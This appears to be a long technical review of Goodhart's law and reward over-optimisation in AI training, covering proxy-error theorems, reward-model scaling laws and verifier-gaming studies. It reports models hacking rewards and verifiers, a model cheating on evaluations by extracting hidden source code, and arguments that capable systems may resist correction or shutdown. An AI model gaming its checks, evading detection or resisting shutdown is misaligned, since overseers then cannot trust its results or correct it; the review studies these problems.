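If s is fixed at any positive value and the threshold goes to infinity, the average eventually falls to zero, roughly as 3/t. If the threshold is fixed and s goes to zero, the average rises to its value for a perfect proxy, which is slightly above t, so the two limits do not commute. In the row for s = 0.01, the average rises from 3.27 to 5.02 and then falls to 0.31. This is over-optimisation, in which further optimisation of the proxy lowers the goal.

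An outcome can pass a high threshold because V is large or because X is. The crossover lies roughly where these are equally likely, at s = t × P(V > t)^(1/3). This gives 0.33 for a threshold of 3 and 0.033 for a threshold of 5, but only 0.0000002 for a threshold of 10. When the threshold is high and s is near the crossover, the average of V as a fraction of t is close to

P(V > t)/(P(V > t) + P(X > t)),

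which is the first toy function, x/(x + y). The formula gives a half at the crossover. The exact figures in the table are 68% and 56% of the full benefit at thresholds of 3 and 5, because some outcomes pass with a moderately large V and a moderately large X.

Best-of-n selection, a common way to optimise a language model's output, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This is roughly equivalent to setting a threshold t that a fraction 1/n of the answers would pass on merit, so a threshold of 3 corresponds to about 740 answers and a threshold of 5 to about 3.5 million. The crossover scale is t × n^(−1/3). Since t grows very slowly with n, the error has to shrink roughly in proportion to n^(−1/3) to preserve the benefit.

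The fixed-proxy conclusion can therefore hold even if the proxy keeps improving. Suppose that s falls as one over the square root of the amount of human feedback. To avoid the conclusion, the feedback would have to grow about as fast as n^(2/3), and a developer who collected it more slowly would still end up with nothing in the limit.

If the error has thinner tails, the proxy needs to improve far less. For an exponentially distributed error with mean m, which neither theorem covers, the average of V is roughly the smaller of t and 1/m. With a fixed proxy, raising t therefore stops helping once t reaches about 1/m, but it never does harm. For the average of V to stay close to t, m only has to shrink as 1/t. At a threshold of 10, a mean error of about 0.1 is enough, whereas the heavy-tailed error needs a scale of two ten-millionths.

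For normal error with standard deviation s, the average of V at a high threshold is about

t/(1 + s²).

This is the independent case of a formula in Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*. The average grows without bound as t does, whether s stays fixed or goes to zero first, so more optimisation helps in either order. A poor proxy wastes a constant share of the effort, which is half if s = 1 and 90% if s = 3. If s never exceeds some value S, the average is at least about t/(1 + S²) on every path. This guarantee no longer holds if the errors grow as the system moves into less familiar territory. For example, if s² grows in proportion to t, the average levels off.

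### Staying close to the original model

Developers often try to prevent over-optimisation by penalising a model for differing from its original version. They measure the difference as a KL divergence, which is zero if both versions give every output the same probability and grows as those probabilities differ more. Kwa and colleagues prove that keeping the KL divergence small does not prevent over-optimisation if the proxy's scores are heavy-tailed.

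In their proof, Kwa and colleagues make very high scores slightly more common. Suppose the error has the 1/x³ tail again, with s = 1, and a new model produces errors above 1,000 once in every 1,000 outputs. The average proxy score rises by about 1.5, at a KL divergence of only 0.013. If the model instead produces errors above a million once in a million outputs, the score rises by the same amount, but the KL divergence is below 0.00003. As this threshold rises further, the KL divergence and any improvement on the true goal both approach zero, while the proxy score stays about 1.5 higher. Kwa and colleagues note that training would not necessarily find such a model. For independent light-tailed error, they prove that loosening the penalty lets the true goal grow without bound, provided the goal has no upper limit.

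They also tested which kind of tail real reward models have. They had Starling 7B-alpha, a medium-sized open reward model, score 16,000 outputs from a chat model, and the scores looked approximately normal. A second test, on random strings of text, was ambiguous. They then searched for outputs with extreme scores. If a model produced the best of these 1% of the time, its average reward would rise by only about 0.026, at a KL divergence of more than 13. This suggests a light tail, though a better search might have found higher scores.

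A model with a limited output length has finitely many possible outputs, so its scores have a maximum and their distribution cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. As with finite magnets, the limit is useful only if the distribution behaves like a heavy-tailed one over the range that optimisation reaches.

### Weak and strong forms of the law

Many goals have an upper limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1, and keep only the share α of outcomes with the highest proxy scores. They call Goodhart's law weak if the proxy and the goal are nearly uncorrelated among the selected outcomes, which makes selecting harder useless, and strong if the correlation is negative, which makes it harmful.

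With independent exponential error, Goodhart's law is weak, and the average goal rises to a plateau that falls short of 1 by about the average error. With power-law error, Goodhart's law is strong, and the average goal rises and then drops back to 1/2, its value without selection. In one example, this happens even though the error's standard deviation is only 1/256 of the goal's.

They also prove a result about a joint limit, without calling it one. Let ε be the error's standard deviation divided by the goal's. The correlation among the selected outcomes goes to 1 if ε goes to zero with α fixed, and to 0 if α goes to zero with ε fixed. But when α shrinks in a certain proportion to ε, the correlation settles at a negative value, which is about −1/2 if the chance of an error above x falls roughly as 1/x³. On this path the proxy becomes nearly perfect overall, yet the correlation is lower than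 in either iterated limit. Checking only the two iterated limits would not reveal this, just as it would not reveal the peak of xy/(x² + y²) on the diagonal.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang cautiously recommend, based on these results, never selecting a share smaller than ε. If a proxy's correlation with the goal is 0.99, this rule would allow keeping as few as the top 14% of candidates. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

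A heavy-tailed error is harmless if the goal has an even heavier tail. The correlation between score and goal among the selected outcomes then goes to 1, because an extreme score nearly always reflects an extreme value of the goal. Heavy-tailed goals also complicate the obvious remedy of capping the reward. Kwa and colleagues point out that financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a capped reward would give a trading system no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses.

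### Error that depends on the goal

The reassuring result about light tails assumes that the error is independent of the goal. Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate this assumption, and they give an example where the result fails without it. In the example, V is standard normal, and the error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and has mean zero at every value of V, but large errors are much more common than large values of V. Almost every outcome that scores above a high threshold therefore has V between −1 and 1.

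They give the limit of the average as 0, but it appears to be 1. Among the outcomes between −1 and 1, those near 1 need a slightly smaller error to pass the threshold, so when the threshold is high, nearly all the outcomes that pass are near 1. Their point still holds, because V stays bounded, whereas Theorem 6 would have implied that it grows without limit.

Not every kind of dependence causes trouble. If a and b are the variances of the goal and the error, c is their covariance, and the two are jointly normal, then Majka and El-Mhamdi find that the average goal approaches

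t × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

They prove this for a goal that varies more than the error. The sign of the result depends on a + c, which is the covariance between the proxy and the goal before selection. So if the variables are jointly normal and the proxy is positively correlated with the goal at the start, selecting on the proxy helps at every threshold. They call this case benign because the goal keeps growing even though its correlation with the proxy among the selected outcomes goes to zero.

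Other kinds of dependence between the goal and the error can make selection harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the average value of the goal goes to minus infinity as selection becomes more extreme. The error has a mean of zero and the same standard deviation at every value of the goal, so checking those two statistics would not reveal the problem. But the tail of the error is thickest where the goal is worst, so more extreme selection increasingly picks outcomes with very low goal values.

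In a second example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors tend to occur where the goal is close to its minimum of zero. Selection drives the average goal from its unselected value of 1 down to zero, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail, the reverse of the usual pattern. Tail thickness is therefore not a safe guide unless one also knows how the error and the goal are related.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a simple recommendation system in which such a dependence could arise. The system adjusts its suggestions to a user whose tastes drift towards what they have already seen, and the proxy underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the proxy and the true goal correlated at 0.8. The version with the highest proxy score scored 986 on the true goal, while the best available version scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang present the simulation as an illustration,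 not as evidence about real platforms.

### A proxy that leaves something out

A proxy can also fail without any random error, by omitting something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that people value, where limited resources force trade-offs between them and the proxy includes only some of them. In its example, a content platform optimises a proxy that includes advertising revenue and engagement quality but omits content diversity and community well-being.

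The list of attributes in the proxy stays fixed in this model. The main theorem is that optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes the overall value below any given level, whichever optimisation method the system uses. The theorem requires the states that are both feasible and worth at least a given amount to form a closed and bounded set, so that going too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. It also requires that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

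A small example meets both conditions. Suppose a platform gives a share x of its feed to advertising and a share y = 1 − x to posts from friends, and that the value is ln x + ln y. The proxy measures only advertising. As x rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the value rises from −1.83 to −1.39. Beyond that, the proxy keeps rising but the value falls, reaching −4.62 at x = 0.99 and going to minus infinity as x goes to 1. If a rule reserves at least a tenth of the feed for friends, the value can't end up below −2.41, which is why the second condition matters.

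Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the proxy change. At regular intervals, a person looks at the current state and gives the system a new proxy containing the attributes that matter most at that point. They prove that this guarantees improvement if the system can't move far between updates, at least until the most important attributes all matter equally. The guarantee therefore depends on the system's speed multiplied by the time between updates. It fails if the speed goes to infinity with the interval fixed, but holds if the interval goes to zero with the speed fixed.

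In the platform example, suppose someone checks once a week and last checked just before x reached 0.5. A system that shifts 1% of the feed per day reaches at most x = 0.57 by the next check, where the value is −1.41, hardly worse than the best. One that shifts 7% per day reaches 0.99. To do equally well with the second system, the person would need to check seven times as often.

The guarantee assumes that the system does not waste resources, that the person knows which attributes currently matter most, and that the system does not interfere with the updates. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell stress the last assumption. It is the hardest to take for granted in a very capable system, and it raises the question of oversight again.

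### A proxy that points in the wrong direction

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain Goodhart's law geometrically for systems that learn by maximising a reward. They represent each way of behaving as a point whose coordinates are how often the system takes each action in each situation. In a finite environment, the possible points form a solid with flat faces. A reward is a direction in this space, and optimising it means moving as far as possible in that direction. The angle θ between the proxy and true reward directions is fixed.

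If θ is below 90 degrees, optimising the proxy from inside the solid at first improves both the proxy and the true reward. The true reward can start to fall when the path reaches a face and has to slide along it. In two dimensions, let the proxy point north and the true reward point θ degrees east of north. The path runs north until it meets a wall, then follows the wall north-west, at φ degrees north of due west. Each metre along the wall adds sin φ to the proxy and sin(φ − θ) to the true reward, so the true reward falls whenever φ is smaller than θ, while the proxy keeps rising.

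The optimiser should therefore stop early, once the proxy's gain per metre, sin φ, drops below sin θ. Anyone can measure this gain without knowing the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues prove a general version of the rule, which prevents a decline in the true reward whenever that reward is within an angle θ of the proxy.

They tested the early-stopping rule on small simulated environments, such as grids that a system has to cross. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The rule prevented this every time, but stopping early gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule also needs an upper bound on θ, and offers no protection if the guessed bound is below the true value.

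The order of limits doesn't matter in a fixed, finite environment, because a sufficiently accurate proxy keeps the loss of true reward small however hard the system optimises. If both reward directions have length 1, fully optimising the proxy loses at most 2 sin(θ/2) × D of true reward, where D is the largest distance between any two points of the solid. That is 17% of D when θ is 10 degrees and under 2% when θ is 1 degree.

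However, greater capability may also give a system new options, which would increase D. For small angles, the bound depends on θ × D, so a proxy good enough for a narrow set of options may be useless for a wide one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem has no such bound because it allows an omitted attribute to fall as far as necessary.

### Arguments for limiting capability or optimisation

Two recent works draw conclusions about advanced AI from theorems of this kind. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study objectives that score outcomes regardless of how the system brings them about. They argue that pursuing any such fixed objective tends to end in catastrophe once the system is capable enough. They measure a proxy's fidelity by the number of bits of information it contains about the designer's true preferences, and argue that a safe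 objective would need an impractically large number.

Their conclusion is much more pessimistic than Theorem 5 because of how they define catastrophe. They compare two ways of failing. A robot with random, untrained controls falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen reward rearranges the world to increase that reward, which would probably be disastrous for everyone else. They count a result as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between these two outcomes.

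Kwa and colleagues model optimisation as selecting outcomes whose proxy score passes a threshold. When heavy-tailed error dominates the score, the selected outcomes are on average no better than unoptimised ones, but also no worse, because they still come from the original distribution. This result applies to filtering the outputs of an existing model. It may be far too optimistic about an agent that plans its own actions, since such an agent can create situations outside that distribution.

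Marklund and colleagues show that the right limit on capability both prevents catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes, so the danger in their model comes from capability that is too great for the objective. They explicitly assume that, given the designer's preferences, the proxy is independent of the environment the system is in. This excludes a designer who watches what the system does there and corrects the objective, as the person in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second model does.

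In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue for limiting how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. They consider two gaps unavoidable. Developers can't write down exactly what they want, and training never produces a system that perfectly satisfies even the objective they write down. The strong form of Goodhart's law can follow if the resulting error has a heavier tail than the goal. Nobody can measure the error's tail because nobody can express the true goal mathematically, and the error could grow in any of the many directions the proxy leaves open. Maier and colleagues therefore regard the strong form as a plausible default.

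They add that a capable agent has reasons to resist correction, which could make a bad outcome permanent. Developers can't tell in advance where further optimisation becomes harmful, so they should either stop early enough to leave a safety margin or restrict the size of the model.

This argument holds the gap between proxy and goal fixed while optimisation continues. Developers revise their proxies, which would answer the argument if the error were light-tailed and independent of the goal. For the heavy-tailed error calculated above, revision would have to reduce the error about as fast as n^(−1/3), so showing that proxies improve is not enough to refute Maier and colleagues. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light tails, which counts against treating the strong form as the default. But experiments on language models have found over-optimisation anyway, and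 Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between the error and the goal causes it.

The proposed limit is also hard to set, because we can't choose a safety margin without knowing where optimisation becomes harmful. The stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues solves this only if we already have a bound on how wrong the proxy is. Experts could estimate that bound by judging a sample of the system's behaviour directly, but they would have to repeat this as the system became capable of things the sample did not include.

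## Measured over-optimisation when the reward model also improves

Experiments can find the point at which further optimisation becomes harmful, as long as they include a measure of the true goal. Having people judge every output would cost too much, so experimenters usually use a large AI model as the judge instead.

A reward model learns from comparisons in which people pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers can optimise for its scores by best-of-n selection, which leaves the language model unchanged, or by reinforcement learning, which trains the model to give high-scoring answers more often.

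Both methods move the outputs away from those of the starting model. The KL divergence measures this shift by taking the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one and averaging the natural logarithm of that ratio over the new outputs. For best-of-n selection it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for a thousand answers and 10.0 for 60,000.

### Gold scores and proxy scores

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They used it to label pairs of answers from a language model, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

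One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy scored "A sponge" highest among 10 answers and an answer about a tornado highest among 100. The tornado answer had a higher proxy score than "A sponge" (0.90 compared with 0.23) but a lower gold score (−0.34 compared with 0.48).

Results for single prompts are erratic, but the averages over many prompts follow smooth curves. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R is close to

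R = d(a − bd) for best-of-n selection

R = d(a − b ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The starting model scores 0. The constant a governs the early gain, b governs how quickly that gain erodes, and both depend on the proxy and the method. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which uses GPT-4's verdicts as the gold score, reports that the second formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

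Independent, normally distributed error would only slow the rise, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers becoming less and less like those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops improving the answers.

### Where the gold score peaks

The algebra from here to the end of the next table is worked out here from the two formulas. For best-of-n selection, the slope of R is a − 2bd, so the gold score peaks at

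d = a/(2b),

where it equals a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b ln d − b, and the peak is at

d = exp(a/b − 1).

Past the peak, the gold score keeps falling. It drops below the starting model's score at twice the peak distance for best-of-n selection and at about 2.7 times for reinforcement learning.

If b stays fixed at any positive value and d goes to infinity, the gold score goes to minus infinity. If b goes to zero first, the gold score becomes a·d, which grows in proportion to d. The two limits do not commute, and the usual Goodhart argument depends on taking d to infinity first.

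A proxy with b = 0 would give a gain of ad. The fraction of that gain left at distance d is 1 − bd/a for best-of-n selection and 1 − (b/a) ln d for reinforcement learning. With a fixed, this fraction depends only on bd for best-of-n and only on b ln d for reinforcement learning. The table shows how the peak moves with b when a = 1, using illustrative values of b.

| b | Best-of-n: peak distance | Answers needed to reach the peak | Reinforcement learning: peak distance |
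|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.25 | 12 | 4.5 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 1,400 | 55 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 2 × 10¹¹ | 8,100 |

Halving b doubles the peak distance for best-of-n selection and more than squares it for reinforcement learning. The two distance columns can't be compared, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection for the same gain.

### How fast the reward model has to grow

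With the number of comparisons held at 90,000, each tenfold increase in the reward model's size lowered b by about the same amount. For reinforcement learning, a hardly changed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 1 and that b is 0.4 for a proxy with 3 million parameters and falls by 0.1 with each tenfold increase. The best-of-n peak is at a distance of 1.25 for 3 million parameters, 2.5 for 300 million and 5 for 3 billion. At 30 billion, b reaches zero and there is no peak. Any trend of this form reaches zero at some finite size, so it can't continue forever. In this experiment b might really reach zero, because a large enough proxy could copy the gold model exactly. A goal that is harder to copy would need a different formula, and the data do not determine which.

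The required growth depends on that formula. If b falls as 1/ln N, where N is the reward model's size, then N must grow exponentially with d to keep the best-of-n peak ahead of d. Since d is only about the square root of ln n for best-of-n selection, N can still grow more slowly than any power of n. For reinforcement learning, N must grow as a power of d. If b falls as a power of N, then N must grow as a power of d for best-of-n selection, but only as a power of ln d for reinforcement learning. In all four cases, if the reward model stops growing while d keeps increasing, d eventually passes the peak.

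Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, so a larger reward model is no substitute for data. Above that threshold, more data helped, but they found no clean law for how much.

### How fast the data have to grow

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived such a law for a simplified model in which the gold scores of different answers are independent and normally distributed. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that the average gain in gold score is at most

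σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold scores and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. The bound holds however cleverly someone uses the comparisons, and they show that a suitable method comes close to it.

With unlimited data, the bound would be σ√(2K), where K is the KL divergence. The achievable gain, as a share of that value, goes to 0 if K goes to infinity with the number of comparisons M fixed, and the bound no longer limits this share if M goes to infinity with K fixed. If ln M grows as cK, with c below 1, the bound allows a share of √c. The bound on the share therefore depends on ln M divided by K, so M has to grow exponentially with K. For best-of-n selection, K is about ln n − 1, so M must grow at least in proportion to n. Aouad and colleagues' method needs M to grow as n².

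With fixed data, the bound levels off instead of falling because it describes the best possible use of the comparisons, and a real proxy can do worse than that.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n selection reached with up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, against 80.3% for a line in √M. A line in ln M explained 99.0%, so the results for that proxy hardly distinguish it from √(ln M). Both forms imply steeply diminishing returns. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies √(ln M) by only 1.4, and doubling √(ln M) from its value at 300,000 would take about 8 × 10²¹ comparisons.

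Developers can also collect the data in rounds, retraining the reward model each time on the language model's latest outputs. Gao and colleagues extend their formula to k equal rounds:

R = d(a − b ln(d/k)).

The peak is now at k × exp(a/b − 1), so it moves out in proportion to the number of rounds. If every round covers the same distance c, the gold score is d(a − b ln c). As long as c is below exp(a/b), this score rises without limit as rounds are added, so over-optimisation never sets in, even though b does not change. The formula assumes that a and b are the same in every round and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the rounds are very short.

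*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes experiments that retrain the reward model between rounds. The most robust approach pooled the comparisons from all rounds and restarted each time from the original fine-tuned language model. Restarting stops the distance from accumulating, so this case differs from the one in the formula. Reward models with 160 million parameters consistently did better than those with 70 million.

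### Larger language models under the same judge

One premise of the Goodhart argument is that a more capable system optimises harder. Gao and colleagues tested this briefly by training language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same small proxy reward model. The larger model started with a better gold score and gained less from training, but both models' gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Greater size alone did not produce more over-optimisation, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

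Later evidence is mixed. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, lists reported trends with model size. The list includes agents that exploited badly specified rewards more as they became more capable, but also a language model with 6.9 billion parameters that over-optimised less than one with 1 billion. Most of the comparisons cover only two to five sizes from one family of models. Canale also proves that if the effort needed to correct a problem is a sum of several power laws in model size, a trend fitted to small models underestimates how steeply the effort rises for large ones.

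Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, varied the size of both the judge and the language model trained with it. The task was creative writing. A 32-billion-parameter judge supplied the gold scores, which they report as Elo ratings. Some of the smaller judges gave only a verdict, while others wrote out their reasoning first.

The gold model rated a 4-billion-parameter language model's writing higher when a larger verdict-only judge had trained it. The peak rating was 1,488 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1,549 with 8 billion and 1,719 with 14 billion, so it can help to use a judge larger than the model it trains. Among the reasoning judges, the one with 8 billion parameters did slightly better than the one with 14 billion.

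With a verdict-only judge fixed at 4 billion parameters, larger language models reached higher gold ratings. With a reasoning judge of the same size, the 8-billion-parameter model reached the highest peak, but did so around step 130 of about 460 and then declined, while the 4-billion-parameter model peaked around step 320. The two smallest models were still near their peaks at the end. This fits the idea that more capable models exploit a fixed judge sooner, but Raychev and colleagues caution that the curves are not enough to establish the cause.

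The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of stories, but the verdict-only judges trained better writers in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not explain the result. In another test, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained better writers than a later version of itself with 82.3%. Accuracy on ordinary examples is therefore a poor measure of proxy fidelity here, because the proxy has to be accurate on the outputs that optimisation leads to.

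Two further studies kept the reward design fixed while the trained model grew:

- In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters trained on medical questions under the same weak verifier, which credited answers for meeting listed criteria. The larger models scored higher with a panel of reference judges. But among the criteria that the verifier newly credited, the share that the panel rejected grew at a similar rate at all three sizes.
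- In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), hacking became less common as models grew from 2 to 32 billion parameters, and also as the reward design improved. A reward based only on outcomes still pointed in the wrong direction at 32 billion. The best combination of size and reward left a hacking rate of 11.9%.

Reward hacking means getting a high reward by exploiting flaws in how the reward is calculated. In these two studies, the fixed-reward problem persisted as capability increased, but did not get drastically worse.

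### Test suites that need not improve

Much recent training uses verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer, for instance by running tests on code. Unlike a reward model, such a program does not automatically improve when developers train larger models or collect more human ratings, so someone has to rewrite it to improve it.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two rival accounts of what happens when the program accepts some wrong answers. One is that training is robust to these mistakes and any hacking comes from the original model. The other is that training amplifies the mistakes.

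A preregistered experiment supports the first account for small models. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two copies of a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters on the same 250 tasks. Zhang rewarded one copy using the original tests, about three per task, and the other using about 105 automatically generated tests per task. After 400 steps, the copy trained with the stricter tests was only 0.2 percentage points ahead on new tasks, and the upper confidence bound on its lead was 0.75 points. The weaker tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points, and nearly half of the suspect programs they rewarded were wrong. But the share of such programs did not grow during training, even in a run twice as long, and the untrained models already made the same mistakes.

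*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports the opposite outcome in a different setting. Before training, the verifier accepted 69.5% of answers, but only 30.5% of answers were correct. After 20 rounds, it accepted 99.4%, and only 2.2% were correct. The different starting points may explain much of the contrast, since more than half of the accepted answers in this experiment were wrong before reinforcement learning began. Training reinforces whatever passes, so a common wrong strategy can displace the right one, whereas scattered mistakes on individual tasks are less likely to spread.

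A better verifier can sometimes remove the problem without having to keep improving. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, used puzzles in which a model has to find a rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones, such as "eastbound trains carry a red car". A simple verifier checks only whether the answer labels the given trains correctly, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. A stricter verifier renames the trains before checking, so a list of names fails but a real rule still passes. They trained two identical models, one with each verifier. With the simple verifier, a gap between how often the model passed and how often it found a real rule appeared partway through training and kept widening, while with the stricter verifier the gap stayed near zero.

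Optimisation pressure can also increase after training, when a model uses more computation on each answer. Helff and colleagues found no such shortcuts from GPT-5-mini at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all the models, they counted 40 shortcuts in the easier half of the task difficulty levels and 458 in the harder half. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) also reports that hacking increased with difficulty for most of five leading models, and that instructions to obey the rules reduced hacking without eliminating it.

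Task difficulty is a third variable that tests on a fixed set of tasks can miss. A more capable model may cheat less on a given task because it can solve that task honestly. But if people then give it harder tasks, its rate of cheating may not fall.

### The time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating also makes capability harder to measure. In June, METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

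| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although both come from the same model and the same recorded attempts. Counting cheats as successes trusts the automatic score without checking it, like reading a proxy score without a gold model. Counting them as failures is closer to what the tasks are meant to measure, but it may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks without cheating, and it works only for cheating that METR detects. METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measurement, and judged from other evidence that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

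The same difficulty affects any claim that hacking declines with scale. METR adds that it could become more worried if future models show much less misconduct, because those models may have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

### What a gold model cannot show

In the riddle experiment, the proxy scored "a pothole" highest of 30,000 answers. The gold model scored it 0.55 and "a sponge" 0.48, so the pothole is the better answer by the experiment's own standard. A person might disagree with that ranking, and the curves would not show the disagreement.

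Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it measures the gap between the proxy and the labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people want. They mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. A proxy that predicted those human judgements perfectly would have rewarded the same behaviour.

The best-of-n formula can be extended to include consistent errors in the labels, although the paper does not do this. Suppose that R now measures what people really want, and that b is the sum of a part due to the proxy's errors in copying the labels and a part b′ due to consistent errors in the labels. More data and a larger reward model can shrink the first part to zero, but the peak then moves out only to a distance of a/(2b′). With a = 1 and b′ = 0.1, that distance is 5, and no reward model trained on those labels can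 move the peak further. Reaching the favourable limit, in which b goes to zero, also requires better labels.

The creative-writing study shows that a gold score can differ greatly from ordinary judgments of quality. Its gold model was trained on votes on Reddit stories and agreed with 79% of the votes on stories it had not seen, all written by people. In one setting, the model that reached a high gold rating began 94% of its stories with the same line. When Raychev and colleagues had a different AI judge compare the best outputs from the two kinds of training, it preferred the output from verdict-only training in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to confirm the gold model's ranking.

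Gao and colleagues also note that their language models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They think that future systems may be able to, and that the paper's formulas may then no longer hold.

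## Capability growing while the training data stays fixed

In a third argument about very capable AI, capability grows without bound while the data on intended behaviour stay fixed. Even flawless labels cover only some of the situations a system will meet, so several goals can fit every training example and still call for different behaviour elsewhere. As a learner improves, its skills carry over to unfamiliar situations, but the intended goal may not, because other goals also fit the data.

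### Goals that fit the same data

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left, must avoid enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the experimenters moved it to random places, the agents still got through the levels, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

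Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent stays competent in a new setting but appears to pursue a different goal. The reward was correct on every training level, so this is not a case of Goodhart's law. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes such feedback as underspecified rather than incorrect. In one of its examples, a 280-billion-parameter language model was prompted with ten worked arithmetic problems, each with two unknown values that it had to ask for. Given 6 + 2, it still asked "What's 6?" before answering. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a newer case, in which the right answer to every training question was option A and the model learned to pick that position.

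A little varied data can help a lot. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it far more reliably. Shah and colleagues trained agents to collect apples, and to pick up shields when monsters were around. Agents trained only on 25-step games, in which monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, but agents trained on 100-step games did not. A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that a different algorithm learned to seek the coin by continuing to learn in the new levels, where it received no reward information.

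These experiments show that the failure can happen, but they don't measure how often it does. Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce the failure, and they did not settle how it changes with scale.

### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares of MIRI thinks scale will make the alignment problem much worse. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he expects that some AI system will at some point become good at physics, engineering and psychology far beyond its training, and will then stop behaving well. He calls this a "sharp left turn".

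His explanation is that many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. Those lessons share a simple logical structure, just as facts about adding apples and facts about adding pebbles share the laws of arithmetic, so training pulls a system towards general competence from many starting points. The goal this competence serves is a "free parameter", and nothing pulls it as strongly towards what the developers want. Competence also gives a system reasons to work around some of its training. For example, a system trained to accept being switched off can work out that it will achieve more if it stays on.

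Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and it produced creatures that enjoy food and sex. When humans became able to reason about reproduction, they invented condoms instead of adopting reproduction as their goal.

The analogy assumes a particular order of limits, though Soares does not put it this way. Natural selection needs many generations to respond, and human technology changed within a few, so the "training" was effectively fixed while capability grew rapidly. Developers, however, can notice a change and retrain. Soares accepts that people who foresee the problem have a better chance than natural selection did, but he thinks current research mostly avoids addressing the problem.

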